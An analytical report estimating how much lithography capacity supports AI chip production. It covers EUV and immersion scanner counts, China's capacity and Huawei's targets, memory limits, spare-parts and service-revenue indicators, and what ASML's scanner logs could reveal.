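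The true figure is probably towards the upper end or somewhat above it. TSMC's 130 machines in mid-2024 made up 56 percent of the world total, which implies a world fleet of about 232. That fleet has since grown by about 80, so TSMC could have reached 200 only by taking almost all of the new machines while SK Hynix, Samsung and others were also buying. The calculation also leaves out TSMC's test wafers, its 6-nanometre chips and its first 2-nanometre chips. Even so, an average of 50 or 60 passes an hour over the year would be close to Patel's 67 and well below the rating of any standard EUV machine. Using rated speeds in the formula would overestimate a fab's output by a factor of about three or more.

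### EUV machines per gigawatt of AI computing

Patel has also worked out how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If the data centre uses Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips, it needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM. The 3-nanometre wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in all. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million passes, which Patel estimates would take three and a half machines.

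The parts that Patel doesn't spell out are consistent with the other layer counts. Five EUV passes for each memory wafer add 850,000 passes, and 14 for each 5-nanometre wafer add 84,000, bringing the total to 2.03 million. Memory accounts for about 40 percent of the EUV work, so counting only the scanners in logic fabs would miss a large share of the machines behind an AI data centre.

The number of machines depends mainly on the speed:

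| Assumed output of one EUV machine | Passes per year | Machines per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 220 wafers an hour, 90% uptime | 1.73 million | 1.2 |
| Patel's 75 wafers an hour, 90% uptime | 590,000 | 3.4 |
| TSMC's 2025 output, if it had 130 machines | 430,000 | 4.7 |
| TSMC's 2025 output, if it had 200 machines | 280,000 | 7.2 |

Each figure counts machines working for a full year. An EUV scanner lasts much longer, so the same three or four machines could supply another gigawatt the next year. Patel's figure is a reasonable middle value, and five would be just as defensible. His figure also applies only to Rubin. A chip that did more computing per wafer and drew the same power would need fewer machines per gigawatt, and one with more memory would need more.

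At three and a half machines per gigawatt, today's 314 machines could supply about 90 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The estimate based on actual wafer production is lower. If all the 3-nanometre wafers made in 2025 had been used for Rubin processors, they would have supplied about 26 gigawatts, leaving none for phones or laptops.

Patel assumed that ASML's yearly output would only slightly exceed 100 EUV machines by 2030, and expected a fleet of about 700 by then, enough for 200 gigawatts a year. ASML has since planned to expand faster. If it makes about 110 standard machines in 2028 and keeps up that rate, the fleet will pass 750 by the end of 2030.

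### The American Enterprise Institute's estimate for China

China has no EUV machines to count, as far as anyone has shown, so estimates of its capacity for AI chips start from immersion scanners. The most detailed public one comes from Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026). They conclude that the immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 alone could sustain "several million" wafer starts of the 7-nanometre class. They don't show the last step of the calculation, but their other numbers allow a reconstruction:

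| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners bought in 2024 | 129 × 70% | about 90 |
| Passes per machine per year | 275 × 8,760 | 2.4 million |
| Passes for all 90 machines | 90 × 2.4 million | 217 million |
| Passes per wafer | 80 steps, with 12 of them doubled or quadrupled | 92 to 116 |
| Wafers per year | 217 million ÷ 92 to 116 | 1.9 to 2.4 million |

The 70 percent share comes from a report by another think tank, the Center for a New American Security's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), so the two publications are not independent evidence for it. If the true share were 60 percent, the result would fall by only a seventh.

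The speed matters more. Fedasiuk and Torres give a range of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the model that most of the buyers received, and they use the lower end to calculate their 2.4 million passes. But that figure assumes that the machines never stop. They call it a theoretical ceiling but don't reduce it to a realistic level in their estimate. Immersion scanners probably come closer to their rated output than EUV machines do, because their lasers produce more than enough light. At 60 percent of the rated output, the 90 machines would make 130 million passes, enough for 1.1 to 1.4 million wafers.

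The number of passes per wafer is the least certain technical input. In the table's calculation, all 80 steps run on immersion scanners, although fabs print many of the coarser layers on dry ones. Tom's Hardware gives a count of 34 patterning steps for a 7-nanometre process without EUV, which probably covers only the layers that need immersion. With 34 passes, the 90 machines could make 6.4 million wafers at full speed, or 3.8 million at 60 percent. The figure of "several million" is therefore plausible only if other scanners print many of the layers.

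The type of multi-patterning also affects the count. Fedasiuk and Torres assume that a fab exposes each critical layer two, three or four times. In self-aligned patterning, the fab prints one set of lines, deposits a film on their sides and removes the original lines, leaving two lines of film for each original. Repeating the process once gives four lines for each printed one. The fab still needs extra exposures to cut the lines where the circuit requires gaps, but it may need fewer than four exposures in total.

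In early 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated in *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* that SMIC's more than a hundred DUV machines could support well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, or about 1,000 per machine. At that rate, ninety machines would make about 1.1 million wafers a year, which matches the bottom of the range above. The agreement is partly luck, though, because SemiAnalysis counted dry scanners as well as immersion ones.

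After these checks, the estimate is roughly one to four million wafers a year if all 90 scanners work on 7-nanometre chips. Some certainly do not, since the buyers included memory makers and fabs that produce older kinds of logic, and some machines may have gone into storage. One to four million wafers would also be comparable to the whole world's output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, whereas Fedasiuk and Torres themselves put China's current production at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry.

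### How few scanners Huawei's target needs

The calculation is more informative in reverse, working back from chips to scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a Huawei target of 1.6 million logic dies for AI accelerators in 2026. A die is the bare piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and some of Huawei's accelerators combine two. The number of scanners needed to meet the target depends on die size and yield. Huawei and SMIC publish neither, but pessimistic values are available for both.

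An ordinary die can be no larger than a scanner's exposure field, which covers 858 square millimetres. Only about 60 whole dies of this size fit on a wafer, because the fields at its rim are incomplete. Fedasiuk and Torres mention a yield as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which is harder than the 7-nanometre one. At that yield, a wafer produces about 12 good dies.

Huawei would then need about 133,000 wafers, which at 116 immersion passes each comes to 15.5 million passes. One scanner at 60 percent of its rated output makes 1.45 million passes a year, so the target would occupy about 11 scanners for a year. China bought around 90 scanners in 2024 and may have about 350 in total.

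The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 11 |
| Yield | 20% | 10% | 21 |
| | | 60% | 4 |
| Immersion passes per wafer | 116 | 160 | 15 |
| | | 34 | 3 |
| Share of rated output | 60% | 30% | 21 |
| | | 90% | 7 |
| Die area | 858 mm² | 429 mm² | 5 |

The figure of 160 passes is based on Fedasiuk and Torres's remark that Chinese fabs may need up to twice as much immersion scanner time per wafer as TSMC. Even if yield, pass count and speed all took their least favourable values, meeting the target would take about 59 scanners, two-thirds of the 2024 purchases. With the most favourable values, it would take less than one scanner.

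Among the technical inputs, yield has the most room to upset the result, because a percentage means little without the size of the chip. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D the average number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 20 percent on a die of 8.6 square centimetres implies 0.19 defects per square centimetre. On a phone processor of one square centimetre, the same process would yield 83 percent. But if the reported 20 percent referred to phone processors, the process would have 1.6 defects per square centimetre, and only about one full-size die in a million would be flawless.

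Huawei could not make AI accelerators that way, so either its process is much better than that or its dies tolerate many defects. Designers of large chips commonly include spare sections so that they can switch off faulty ones. Making 1.6 million dies would take the full capacity of the Chinese immersion fleet only if yield fell to about 0.6 percent.

Allocation, meaning the share of the scanners' work that goes into AI chips, has a much wider range than any of these. With the starting values in the table, 350 scanners could in theory print about 52 million good AI dies a year. If China devoted 1 percent of their passes to AI chips, it would get about 520,000 dies, and at 10 percent, 5.2 million. Huawei's target requires about 3 percent. The Chinese fleet could therefore print far more AI dies than Huawei has planned, and actual output depends on what the owners choose to print. Adding 90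 scanners to the fleet would raise the theoretical maximum by a quarter, but moving ten from older chips to AI dies could nearly double Huawei's production.

Such a move would take time. A fab needs matching etching and deposition equipment, and its engineers have to bring each scanner's overlay within the tighter limits of a finer process. Some of the scanners also belong to memory makers or to foreign companies that would not hand them over. Still, SemiAnalysis took the possibility seriously in 2023, arguing that it was not enough to stop new shipments because Western governments did not know which processes the existing machines were running.

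Even the number of immersion scanners may not strictly limit chip production, because dry scanners might substitute for them. SemiAnalysis calculated that a dry 193-nanometre scanner with self-aligned quadruple patterning could print the 40-nanometre spacing between wires in TSMC's 7-nanometre process. This would cost more than using immersion scanners, and alignment would be difficult.

Counting dies isn't enough to work out how much AI computing China gains, either. Patel points out that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips come from the same process generation, yet Blackwell can run some large language models about 20 times as fast. Much of that gain comes from faster connections between chips, which a scanner count doesn't measure.

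### When memory or packaging sets the limit

An AI accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as a logic die. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the logic die, and an advanced packaging process joins the two. Most leading accelerators outside China use TSMC's version of this process, called CoWoS.

In 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging were scarcer than logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12 percent of its 3- to 5-nanometre logic wafers. The rest went into phones, computers, networking equipment and other products. TSMC's scanners could therefore be fully occupied while a memory shortage limited AI chip production. If the four companies had found enough memory and packaging to double their production, they could have outbid phone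 makers for the extra logic wafers, which the scanners already in place could have made.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main constraint on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM after that. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and logic supply to tighten as chips such as Rubin move to 3 nanometres. Scanner counts may therefore be a better guide to AI chip output in the next few years than they were in 2025, at least outside China.

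A memory shortage also increases memory makers' demand for scanners. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200, and a wafer of HBM stores only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Each wafer also needs more passes through the scanners. ASML said in its July 2026 investor call, transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), that the number of EUV and immersion layers was rising at the 1b and 1c generations. Going from four EUV layers to five reduces the number of wafers the same machines can make by 20 percent. According to Epoch, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV scanners to get more memory.

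In China the memory constraint is tighter. Epoch says Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American export controls closed the market. If each of Huawei's dies needs four stacks, that month's deliveries would be enough for 1.75 million dies, slightly more than the 2026 target. But Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025, which would have used at least 3.2 million stacks, and other Chinese companies wanted stacks too.

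It is unclear what has replaced that supply. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume as of November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. If a Chinese memory maker starts volume production, it will need immersion scanners for the memory chips, perhaps more than SMIC needs for the processors.

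If Huawei runs short of memory, SMIC can switch the same scanners to phone processors, which keeps them busy but lowers AI output, or leave some of them idle. It can also keep printing AI dies for Huawei to store until memory arrives. Huawei has done something similar, since most of its 2025 accelerators contained dies that TSMC made before sanctions cut off the supply. Epoch assumes that even without a shortage, a logic wafer takes 10 to 16 weeks to become a finished accelerator. Stockpiling dies could extend that delay to more than a year, so a busy year on the 7-nanometre line might not add to AI computing power until the next.

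## Engineers' visits and spare parts as signs of use

Service records can help show how heavily lithography machines are used, which a count of machines cannot. In principle, the number of parts worn out across a country's machines could be used to estimate total output to within a few percent. In practice, owners hoard parts, repair them locally or buy them from suppliers other than ASML, and each of these can distort the estimate far more than random variation does.

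### How field service works

ASML's engineers are at large fabs all the time, so there may be no visits to count. Filling one post around the clock takes about four people working twelve-hour shifts, so the roughly 10,000 engineers Gilli and colleagues count could fill at most 2,500 posts at once.

The size of a resident team changes too slowly to track a fab's monthly output. Because training takes close to a year, ASML has to hire for the machines it expects to maintain next year. A sudden increase in engineers at one fab more likely means that new scanners are being installed, since installation takes far more people than maintenance.

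Planned maintenance is easier to count. The American Enterprise Institute puts the interval for immersion scanners at about six months and notes that ASML often does this work on site in China. If China has 350 of these machines, they need about 700 planned services a year, or two a day. Counting the services would give a good estimate of how many scanners the owners want to keep in working order. But if the schedule follows the calendar, the count would be a poor measure of output, because a scanner that prints 5,000 wafers a day would get two services a year, the same as one that prints 500.

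ASML's engineers now use AI to diagnose machines, which the company says can make preventive maintenance more efficient. If the engineers start replacing parts when they are worn instead of on a fixed date, service records will more closely reflect how much the machines are used.

Emergency repairs depend more on use. When a part breaks, engineers can often identify it from the scanner's data before they open the machine, but the scanner stands idle until a replacement arrives. ASML therefore keeps spares close to its customers. Kranenburg and van Houtum modelled this network in *A new partial pooling structure for spare parts networks* (2009). If the nearest warehouse has run out of a part, another in the region sends it, and if none of them has it, a central warehouse makes an emergency shipment. They found that ASML could get most of the benefit of sharing stock with only a few local warehouses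 supplying the others.

Deliveries of spare parts are harder to interpret from outside when fabs share stock. A part that arrives at a warehouse in Shanghai could end up in any of several fabs, perhaps in another province. The amount of stock also depends on the price of the part and on how long customers will tolerate a stopped machine, so a full warehouse isn't a sign of busy scanners. A record of which machine an engineer installed the part in is more useful.

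Many worn parts then go back to ASML, which runs warehouses and repair centres for used parts. In 2025 it reused 90 percent of the parts returned from customers' fabs and its own factories, though this figure doesn't show how many worn parts owners return. The company is also doing more repairs near the customer, which saves time and transport.

Engineers also install upgrades. Bringing a standard EUV machine up to its full speed in 2025 could involve a stronger light source, a new wafer handler and faster stages to carry the wafer. The parts removed during an upgrade may still have years of use left, so an outsider who counted them as worn out would overestimate how much the machine had printed.

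### Parts that wear and parts that age

According to Gilli and colleagues, an EUV machine has roughly 700,000 parts, including those inside its subsystems. Only a small minority are useful for estimating output, and most of these are in or near the path of the light.

An immersion scanner gets its light from a laser that fires thousands of pulses a second through a chamber of gas. Each pulse erodes the chamber's electrodes slightly, so engineers measure a chamber's life in pulses instead of years. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes many of these lasers, has sold service contracts that charge customers by the pulse. The optics closest to the laser also degrade with the amount of light that passes through them. In an EUV machine, the light comes from exploding droplets of tin. The tin gradually coats the mirror that collects the light, and the droplet generator wears out as it runs.

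Other parts fail mainly with age. Seals harden, power supplies burn out and circuit boards corrode, whether or not the scanner is exposing wafers. Pumps and cooling systems are in between, because they usually keep running while the machine waits for work. Demand for such parts depends mostly on how many machines are switched on and how old they are. ASML's redesign of the electronics in its PAS 5500 machines is an extreme case, since it would create demand for new circuit boards even if the machines were printing less.

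For any part, the number of replacements that one machine needs in a year is roughly

λ = a + b × wafer passes per year

where a is the rate of failures from age and b the wear from each pass. For a pure wear part a is zero, and halving a fab's output halves the demand for replacements. For a pure age part b is zero, and the same change has no effect. If age and wear each cause half the failures at full production, halving the output reduces demand by only a quarter.

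Even the wear parts that best indicate use show how much exposure a machine has done, not how many chips the fab has finished. Test wafers, reprinted layers and high doses of light all use up laser pulses, and a fab with poor yield wears out its lasers as fast as a good one. The number of worn parts can therefore replace the capacity formula's guesses about speed and idle time, but not those about passes per wafer and yield.

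### How many parts an estimate needs

Planners usually treat failures as random events that occur at a steady average rate, which is also how Kranenburg and van Houtum modelled demand. If each machine needs λ replacements a year and there are N machines, the expected total is λN. The actual total varies from year to year with a standard deviation of √(λN), so the typical relative error is

√(λN) ÷ λN = 1 ÷ √(λN)

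The error shrinks as the number of replacements grows, but slowly. Halving it takes four times as many.

Suppose a laser module lasts for a million wafer passes, a round number chosen for simplicity. The ten immersion scanners in the previous section's hypothetical fab together made 14 million passes a year. Each scanner would need 1.4 modules a year, and the fab would need 14, with a typical error of 27 percent.

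That is too imprecise to measure output but often good enough to tell a busy fab from a quiet one. At half its normal output, the same fab would need seven modules in an average year. An outsider who called the fab busy if it used ten or more would be wrong about 11 percent of the time when it ran at normal output and about 17 percent of the time when it ran at half. Waiting another year or tracking several kinds of part would reduce these errors. Five kinds with the same replacement rate would give 70 replacements a year at normal output and an error of 12 percent in the output estimate, provided they failed independently. They would not if, for example, a power cut damaged several at once.

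Parts that wear out predictably give more precise estimates than the formula suggests. If every module lasted exactly a million passes, the only randomness in the fab's total would come from how worn each scanner's module was at the start of the year, and the total would typically vary by about 1.5 modules, or 11 percent. Real parts fall somewhere between this case and purely random failure.

The random error is smaller for a whole country, which replaces many more modules. If China has 350 immersion scanners that each make 1.45 million passes a year (60 percent of the rated output used earlier), they need about 510 modules a year, and the random error is 4 percent. A single month would bring only about 42 replacements, raising the error to 15 percent, but a large drop in production would still be visible.

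This method also works without knowing how many scanners China has. If its fabs wore out 510 modules that each lasted a million passes, they made 510 million passes, whether they used 300 scanners or 400. But the estimate requires an accurate lifetime for the part. If modules last 1.2 million passes, the result is a sixth too low, and more data won't correct it. Outsiders have to guess the lifetimes, which ASML can work out from its service records.

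A national total would not show how much of the work went into AI chips, which was the biggest uncertainty in the previous section. The records of a single advanced fab are more useful for that, despite their larger error. A year's part replacements would normally be enough to tell whether the fab is running two scanners hard or ten.

### Hoarding, repair and other suppliers

The calculation so far assumes that an outsider knows how many parts wear out. Usually the best an outsider can hope to know is how many arrive, and the two are related as follows:

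imports = parts used + growth in owners' stocks − parts repaired locally − parts bought elsewhere

Stockpiling is the most serious distortion in estimates of China's chip production based on parts imports. Fabs there have already stockpiled scanners, and the MATCH Act's proposed limits on servicing give them a reason to stockpile parts too. That would raise imports in a year when output may not have changed. If imports later stopped, the fabs could run on their stocks for a while, but an estimate based on imports would show no production. Owners with surplus scanners can also use one machine to supply parts for the rest.

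Local repair biases the estimate the other way. A module that ASML repairs at a centre inside China goes back into a scanner without crossing the border again, so the repair would appear in ASML's records but not in customs tables. As ASML moves more repairs closer to its customers, imports of some parts could fall even while Chinese fabs print more wafers. Repaired parts may also wear out sooner than new ones, which would increase replacements without any increase in output.

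ASML's records would also omit purchases from other suppliers. *ASML deserved better* (van der Lugt, 2025) says that if ASML withholds parts, owners can often find them on the second-hand market or turn to other manufacturers. This is more plausible for a pump or a power supply than for a lens, and for an old machine than for a recent one.

The following table applies each distortion to the Chinese fleet, which uses 510 modules a year in every row. The percentages are hypothetical.

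| What the owners do | Modules imported in a year | Error in the estimate of output |
|---|---|---|
| Import every module they use | 510 | None |
| Also add six months' supply to their stocks | 765 | 50% too high |
| Get 30% of replacements from repairs in China | 357 | 30% too low |
| Get 20% of replacements from other suppliers in China | 408 | 20% too low |
| All three at once | 510 | None, by coincidence |

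All of these errors are much larger than the 4 percent due to chance. The last row shows why a plausible result does not prove that the method works. If the owners stopped adding to their stocks the next year and changed nothing else, imports would fall by half with no change in production.

An outsider with more detailed records could detect some of this. Heavier use raises demand for parts that wear out with use but has little effect on demand for parts that deteriorate with age, whereas an owner preparing for a cut-off in supply would want both. A sudden rise in orders for circuit boards and seals along with laser modules therefore points to stockpiling. The test can miss stockpiling by an owner short of money or storage space, who might hoard only the parts that run out first.

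Returned parts are better evidence of use than deliveries, because a fab has a worn module to send back only after engineers replace it. Returns can understate use, though, because owners can keep their worn parts to repair them or to study how ASML made them. A third check is to compare deliveries with service work. If a fab receives 20 modules and ASML's engineers install 12, the other eight are probably in storage, unless the fab's own staff installed them.

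ASML can make all these comparisons for the machines it services, but outsiders can make almost none. Customs tables group many different spares under one code and record their value, so one expensive optical module can count for as much as hundreds of cheap seals.

### Service revenue as a public indicator

Every quarter, ASML reports its revenue from service and upgrades as Installed Base Management sales, a single figure that reflects all this activity. The figures below come from its results and, for the second half of 2026, from *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), an interview with its chief executive and finance chief.

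| Period | Service and upgrade sales |
|---|---|
| 2024 | €6.5 billion |
| 2025 | €8.2 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | €2.5 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | €2.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | €3.3 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | €3.7 billion |
| 2026 (including the forecast) | about €12.2 billion |

There is good evidence that this revenue rises when customers use their machines more. *Financial performance*, in ASML's 2025 annual report, attributes that year's 26 percent rise mainly to a larger installed base, heavier machine use by "certain customers", and more EUV machine upgrades. ASML's *2024 Financial performance section* also mentions heavier use at certain customers. Neither report names these customers or indicates how much they contributed.

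A rough calculation suggests that heavier use contributed little to the rise in ASML's service costs in 2025. ASML sold 48 EUV machines that year into a fleet of some 255 to 285, so the fleet grew by 17 to 19 percent. The cost of providing service and upgrades, which should follow parts and labour more closely than revenue does, rose by 20 percent, from €3.4 billion to €4.0 billion. If costs had grown in step with the EUV fleet, they would have risen by almost as much with no change in use. Because the much larger DUV fleet grew more slowly, heavier use could explain some of the rise, but so could higher wages and the cost of upgrade parts.

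The revenue figure is hard to interpret mainly because of upgrades, some of which involve almost no physical work. ASML (2026) told investors in July that many upgrades are "software led" and take little machine time, so customers get more output immediately. Such an upgrade can bring in a lot of revenue without an engineer replacing any parts.

Other upgrades are part of the price of a new machine. ASML says it brought its latest standard EUV scanners up to full speed after delivery, which moved a substantial part of its EUV revenue from machine sales to the service and upgrade line. That revenue reflects deliveries, and ASML would have received it whether or not the scanners were busy.

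The quarterly figures for 2025 suggest that the mix of service and upgrades can change while their combined sales stay the same. In *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company said that upgrades had been strong in the first half of the year and that it expected service to drive the second. ASML reported €2.0 billion for the third quarter (ASML, 2025) and €2.1 billion for the fourth. That leaves €4.1 billion of the year's total for the first half, the same as for the second. If the forecast was right, an increase in service work offset a fall in upgrades.

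In 2026, upgrades made the figure even harder to use. The figure for the third quarter was about 65 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025, and €400 million above ASML's own forecast from three months earlier. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributed the difference mainly to upgrades, and trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reports the same explanation from Fouquet, the chief executive. In July ASML expected this part of its business to grow by more than 30 percent over the year, and by October it expected about 50 percent.

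ASML doesn't say how much of the total comes from upgrades, so the growth figure is little help in judging use. Suppose upgrades made up 30 percent of the 2025 total. The 2026 figures would then fit either service growing by 10 percent and upgrade sales by about 140 percent, or service growing by 30 percent and upgrade sales by about 95 percent. The EUV fleet grew by between 10 and 30 percent, so the first case would suggest that each machine was getting less service than before, and the second that each was getting more.

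Upgrade sales give some indirect evidence of how heavily scanners are used. ASML (2026) described installed-base products as a very fast way for customers to increase capacity, and a chipmaker with idle scanners has little reason to pay for more speed. The surge in sales therefore suggests that many fabs were running close to their limits in 2026. But customers' announcements and ASML's waiting list already showed this. The sales figure also covers the whole world, so a rise in Taiwan could hide a fall in China, where an independent measure of use would be most valuable.

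### The December 2025 story about parts for China

Records of individual deliveries occasionally become public. In December 2025 the Dutch news programmes NOS and Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied parts to customers in China, including a subsidiary of the state-owned defence group CETC. Four anonymous experts told the reporters the parts were "crucial" to running ASML's machines. The story led to calls for tighter rules. Judith Huismans of the research institute RAND Europe raised the possibility of broad export restrictions on parts, and Rem Korteweg of the Dutch think tank Clingendael Institute questioned ASML's judgment in making the deliveries.

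Van der Lugt, a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Center, objected that the report named neither the parts nor the machines they were for. It did not separate old technology from new, or trivial components from strategic ones. Nieuwsuur had suggested a link to quantum sensors, but van der Lugt argued that makers of such sensors use old kinds of chips made on old machines. Van der Lugt also thought a general restriction would not work, because the Dutch government lacks the staff and expertise to check every component that goes into a lithography machine.

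Van der Lugt's criticism of the missing details is convincing. Calling a part crucial to a scanner's operation means little, because even a burst cooling hose can stop the whole machine. Van der Lugt is less convincing when treating the deliveries as ordinary business. ASML may well have had contracts to fulfil and good reasons to control the quality of its spares, but that doesn't settle whether it should help a defence group keep its machines running. Van der Lugt would also need to specify which parts customers could get elsewhere, since some are much easier to replace than others.

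The deliveries show only that the CETC subsidiary probably had at least one ASML machine, or serviced one for somebody else, and wanted to keep it working. How much the machine printed is unknown. A single delivery is far too little data for the method described above, which has a relative error of 100 percent when one replacement is expected, and the part might have gone straight into storage.

The reporters would have learned much more from a part number. An engineer could have used it to identify which machines the part fits and to judge whether the part wears out with use. A replacement laser chamber for a recent immersion scanner would have been evidence that a machine able to print 7-nanometre chips was being used heavily. A circuit board for a PAS 5500 would have shown only that someone was still running a scanner from the 1990s.

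## What the machines record, and who can read it

Scanners log every wafer they process, so their records measure production more directly than spare parts do. Anyone with the full logs of a fab's scanners could replace several of the guesses in the capacity formula with counts. But few people can read those logs. The fab has them and ASML receives some of them. As far as is publicly known, governments have obtained sales figures but no production logs.

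### How an exposure becomes a record

A scanner has to measure constantly to work. It aligns each wafer with the mask before exposure and controls the dose of light throughout, as *Photolithography Control System* (2024) describes. Many scanners have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. The machine stores many of the alignment readings, doses and times that this work produces.

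TU Eindhoven's *Logs and models in complex engineering production systems* compares the logs of ASML's machines to a diary of everything that happens inside them. Some ASML engineers see the machines as black boxes and depend on the logs to find out what went wrong.

*Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (Li and van Leeuwen, 2022) gives a fictional sample log in which each line has a machine number, an event code, a severity level, a description and a time to the second. A real lithography machine can have thousands of different event codes and generate millions of entries in a fairly short time.

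Li and van Leeuwen wanted to predict faults in the robots that load and unload wafers. They had logs from 12 machines on which engineers had replaced robot parts, with 23,000 to 107,000 messages per machine. They counted how often each code occurred each day and looked for days when the count was unusual. They kept the codes whose unusual days coincided with, or came before, odd readings from the robots' position sensors.

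A standard detection program found the fault in 11 of the 12 cases when it used only the 40 codes left for each machine. When it used all the codes, it found the five sudden faults but none of the seven gradual ones, probably because irrelevant entries obscured the early signs. The results are preliminary, and the machines were all similar.

Someone with the same daily counts could estimate production. A robot has to load every wafer, so counting any code that occurs once per load also counts the wafers. A fab that wanted to share fault data without revealing its output would have to remove both the wafer totals and every code whose frequency rises and falls with them.

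### What the logs could reveal

| Kind of data | What it could reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed | Wafer passes, hour by hour | How many passes each finished wafer needed |
| Time in each machine state | How much of the year went into production | Whether a "test" was really production |
| Dose and illumination | How fine and dense the pattern is | Whether the chip is logic or memory |
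| Alignment and overlay errors | How well the layers line up | Whether the chip needed that accuracy |
| Size of the exposure field | An upper limit on the size of the chip | Whether the field held one chip or several |
| Faults | Wear and repairs | Who supplied the new part |
| Software version | What the machine is able to do | Whether the owner uses it |

The wafer count is the most useful entry, but it counts a wafer again each time it passes through a scanner. To work out how many wafers the fab finishes, an outsider also needs to know which lot each pass belonged to (a lot is a batch of wafers, usually 25, that travels through the fab together). The ten-scanner fab imagined earlier makes about 1.17 million immersion passes a month. If the lot numbers showed that each wafer made 40 passes, the fab would be finishing 29,000 wafers a month, compared with 117,000 wafers with much coarser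 features if each made ten. Lot numbers would therefore help an outsider estimate both the fab's output and its process generation.

Exposure settings also hint at a chip's generation. To print dense lines near its 36-nanometre limit, an immersion scanner has to light the mask at steep angles from two opposite sides. Coarser layers don't need such steep angles. A fab that uses the steep-angle setting for many layers of the same wafer is probably multi-patterning. But DRAM also has many dense parallel lines, so the setting alone would not distinguish an AI processor from a memory chip.

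The US Commerce Department uses overlay as the key measure of which scanners to restrict, as ChinaTalk's *Lithography* explains. A log would contain a lot of overlay data, some of it predicted instead of measured. Fabs can't measure overlay on every wafer, and the scanner has little time to check alignment marks before an exposure, since the check must not take longer than exposing the previous wafer. ASML therefore developed software that predicts the overlay of every wafer from the marks the scanner does measure, according to MathWorks' *ASML Develops Virtual Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning*.

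The overlay error at which a fab rejects a wafer and prints the layer again would be better evidence of advanced chip production than the overlay it achieves. An accurate scanner lines up coarse layers as well as fine ones, so good overlay doesn't prove that the chips are advanced. A tight limit means reprinting more wafers, and a fab wouldn't pay for that unless the chip needed it.

The size of the exposure field might identify the chip being made. Designers fit as many chips into a field as they can, so the field's exact dimensions depend on the chip's. Someone who had taken apart one of Huawei's accelerators and measured its dies could look for fields of matching size. A match would suggest that the machine was printing those dies, though a group of phone processors could fill a field of nearly the same size.

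The log may also contain the names of masks and recipes (the stored settings for each job), but the fab chooses those names, and they can be codes that an outsider couldn't match to a customer's chip without the fab's key. An outsider could use the logs to determine the machines' speed and idle time, and perhaps the number of passes per wafer. The logs don't show how many of the chips worked, so yield would stay uncertain, as would the share of capacity that goes into AI chips.

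Even idle time needs some interpretation. ASML's *Data Science Internship*, a job notice for a student project starting in September 2026, explains that the company's software works out each machine's state from its event logs. The states follow SEMI E10, an industry standard that separates productive time from standby, engineering work and several kinds of downtime. The software misreads some sequences of tasks and has trouble interpreting tests. It also doesn't use the logbooks where operators write down what they intended. Correcting the results takes a lot of manual work and delays the final record. A fab could exploit this weakness to hide production by labelling the wafers as tests, although the count of passes would still include them.

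### From the scanner to the fab's computers

A fab's central program, the manufacturing execution system, tracks each lot and routes it to its next step. Slides by ASML (2022) show the scanner's software connected to this system through an industry-standard interface. In most fabs this interface is SECS/GEM, a set of message formats that lets the central system start jobs, select recipes and collect reports from machines of any make. A fab's own records therefore include its Nikon scanners, which are missing from ASML's records.

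The central system also connects each lot with a product, which the scanner log does not. A dataset from a factory run by Seagate, a maker of disk drives, gives an idea of what companies are willing to release. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) analyses 10,865 records of 22 lots that the factory processed between June and August 2025. Each record covers one lot at one step and divides the time into 14 parts, such as processing and waiting. The released version leaves out product details, recipes and yields, which an outsider would most want to know.

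The remaining data covers an average of about 490 steps per lot and includes the type of operation. If a chipmaker released logic-chip data in this form, a reader could count how often each lot went to lithography and make a fair guess at the process, even without any product names.

### From the fab to ASML

ASML collects event logs from "thousands of machines in the field", according to TU Eindhoven's *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML*. Only 314 EUV machines are in use, so these must include many DUV scanners. ASML's software describes each failure as a set of standard symptoms, compares them with rules and earlier failures, and can often recommend a repair in near real time.

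ASML looks at productivity as well as faults. Its *Customer support* mentions software that can find "potential productivity deficiencies" in a customer's fab, along with benchmark studies to compare performance. Finding such deficiencies would seem to require knowing roughly how many wafers the machines were processing. The 2022 slides also describe testing new software against customers' use of their systems, so at least some customers let ASML see how they use them.

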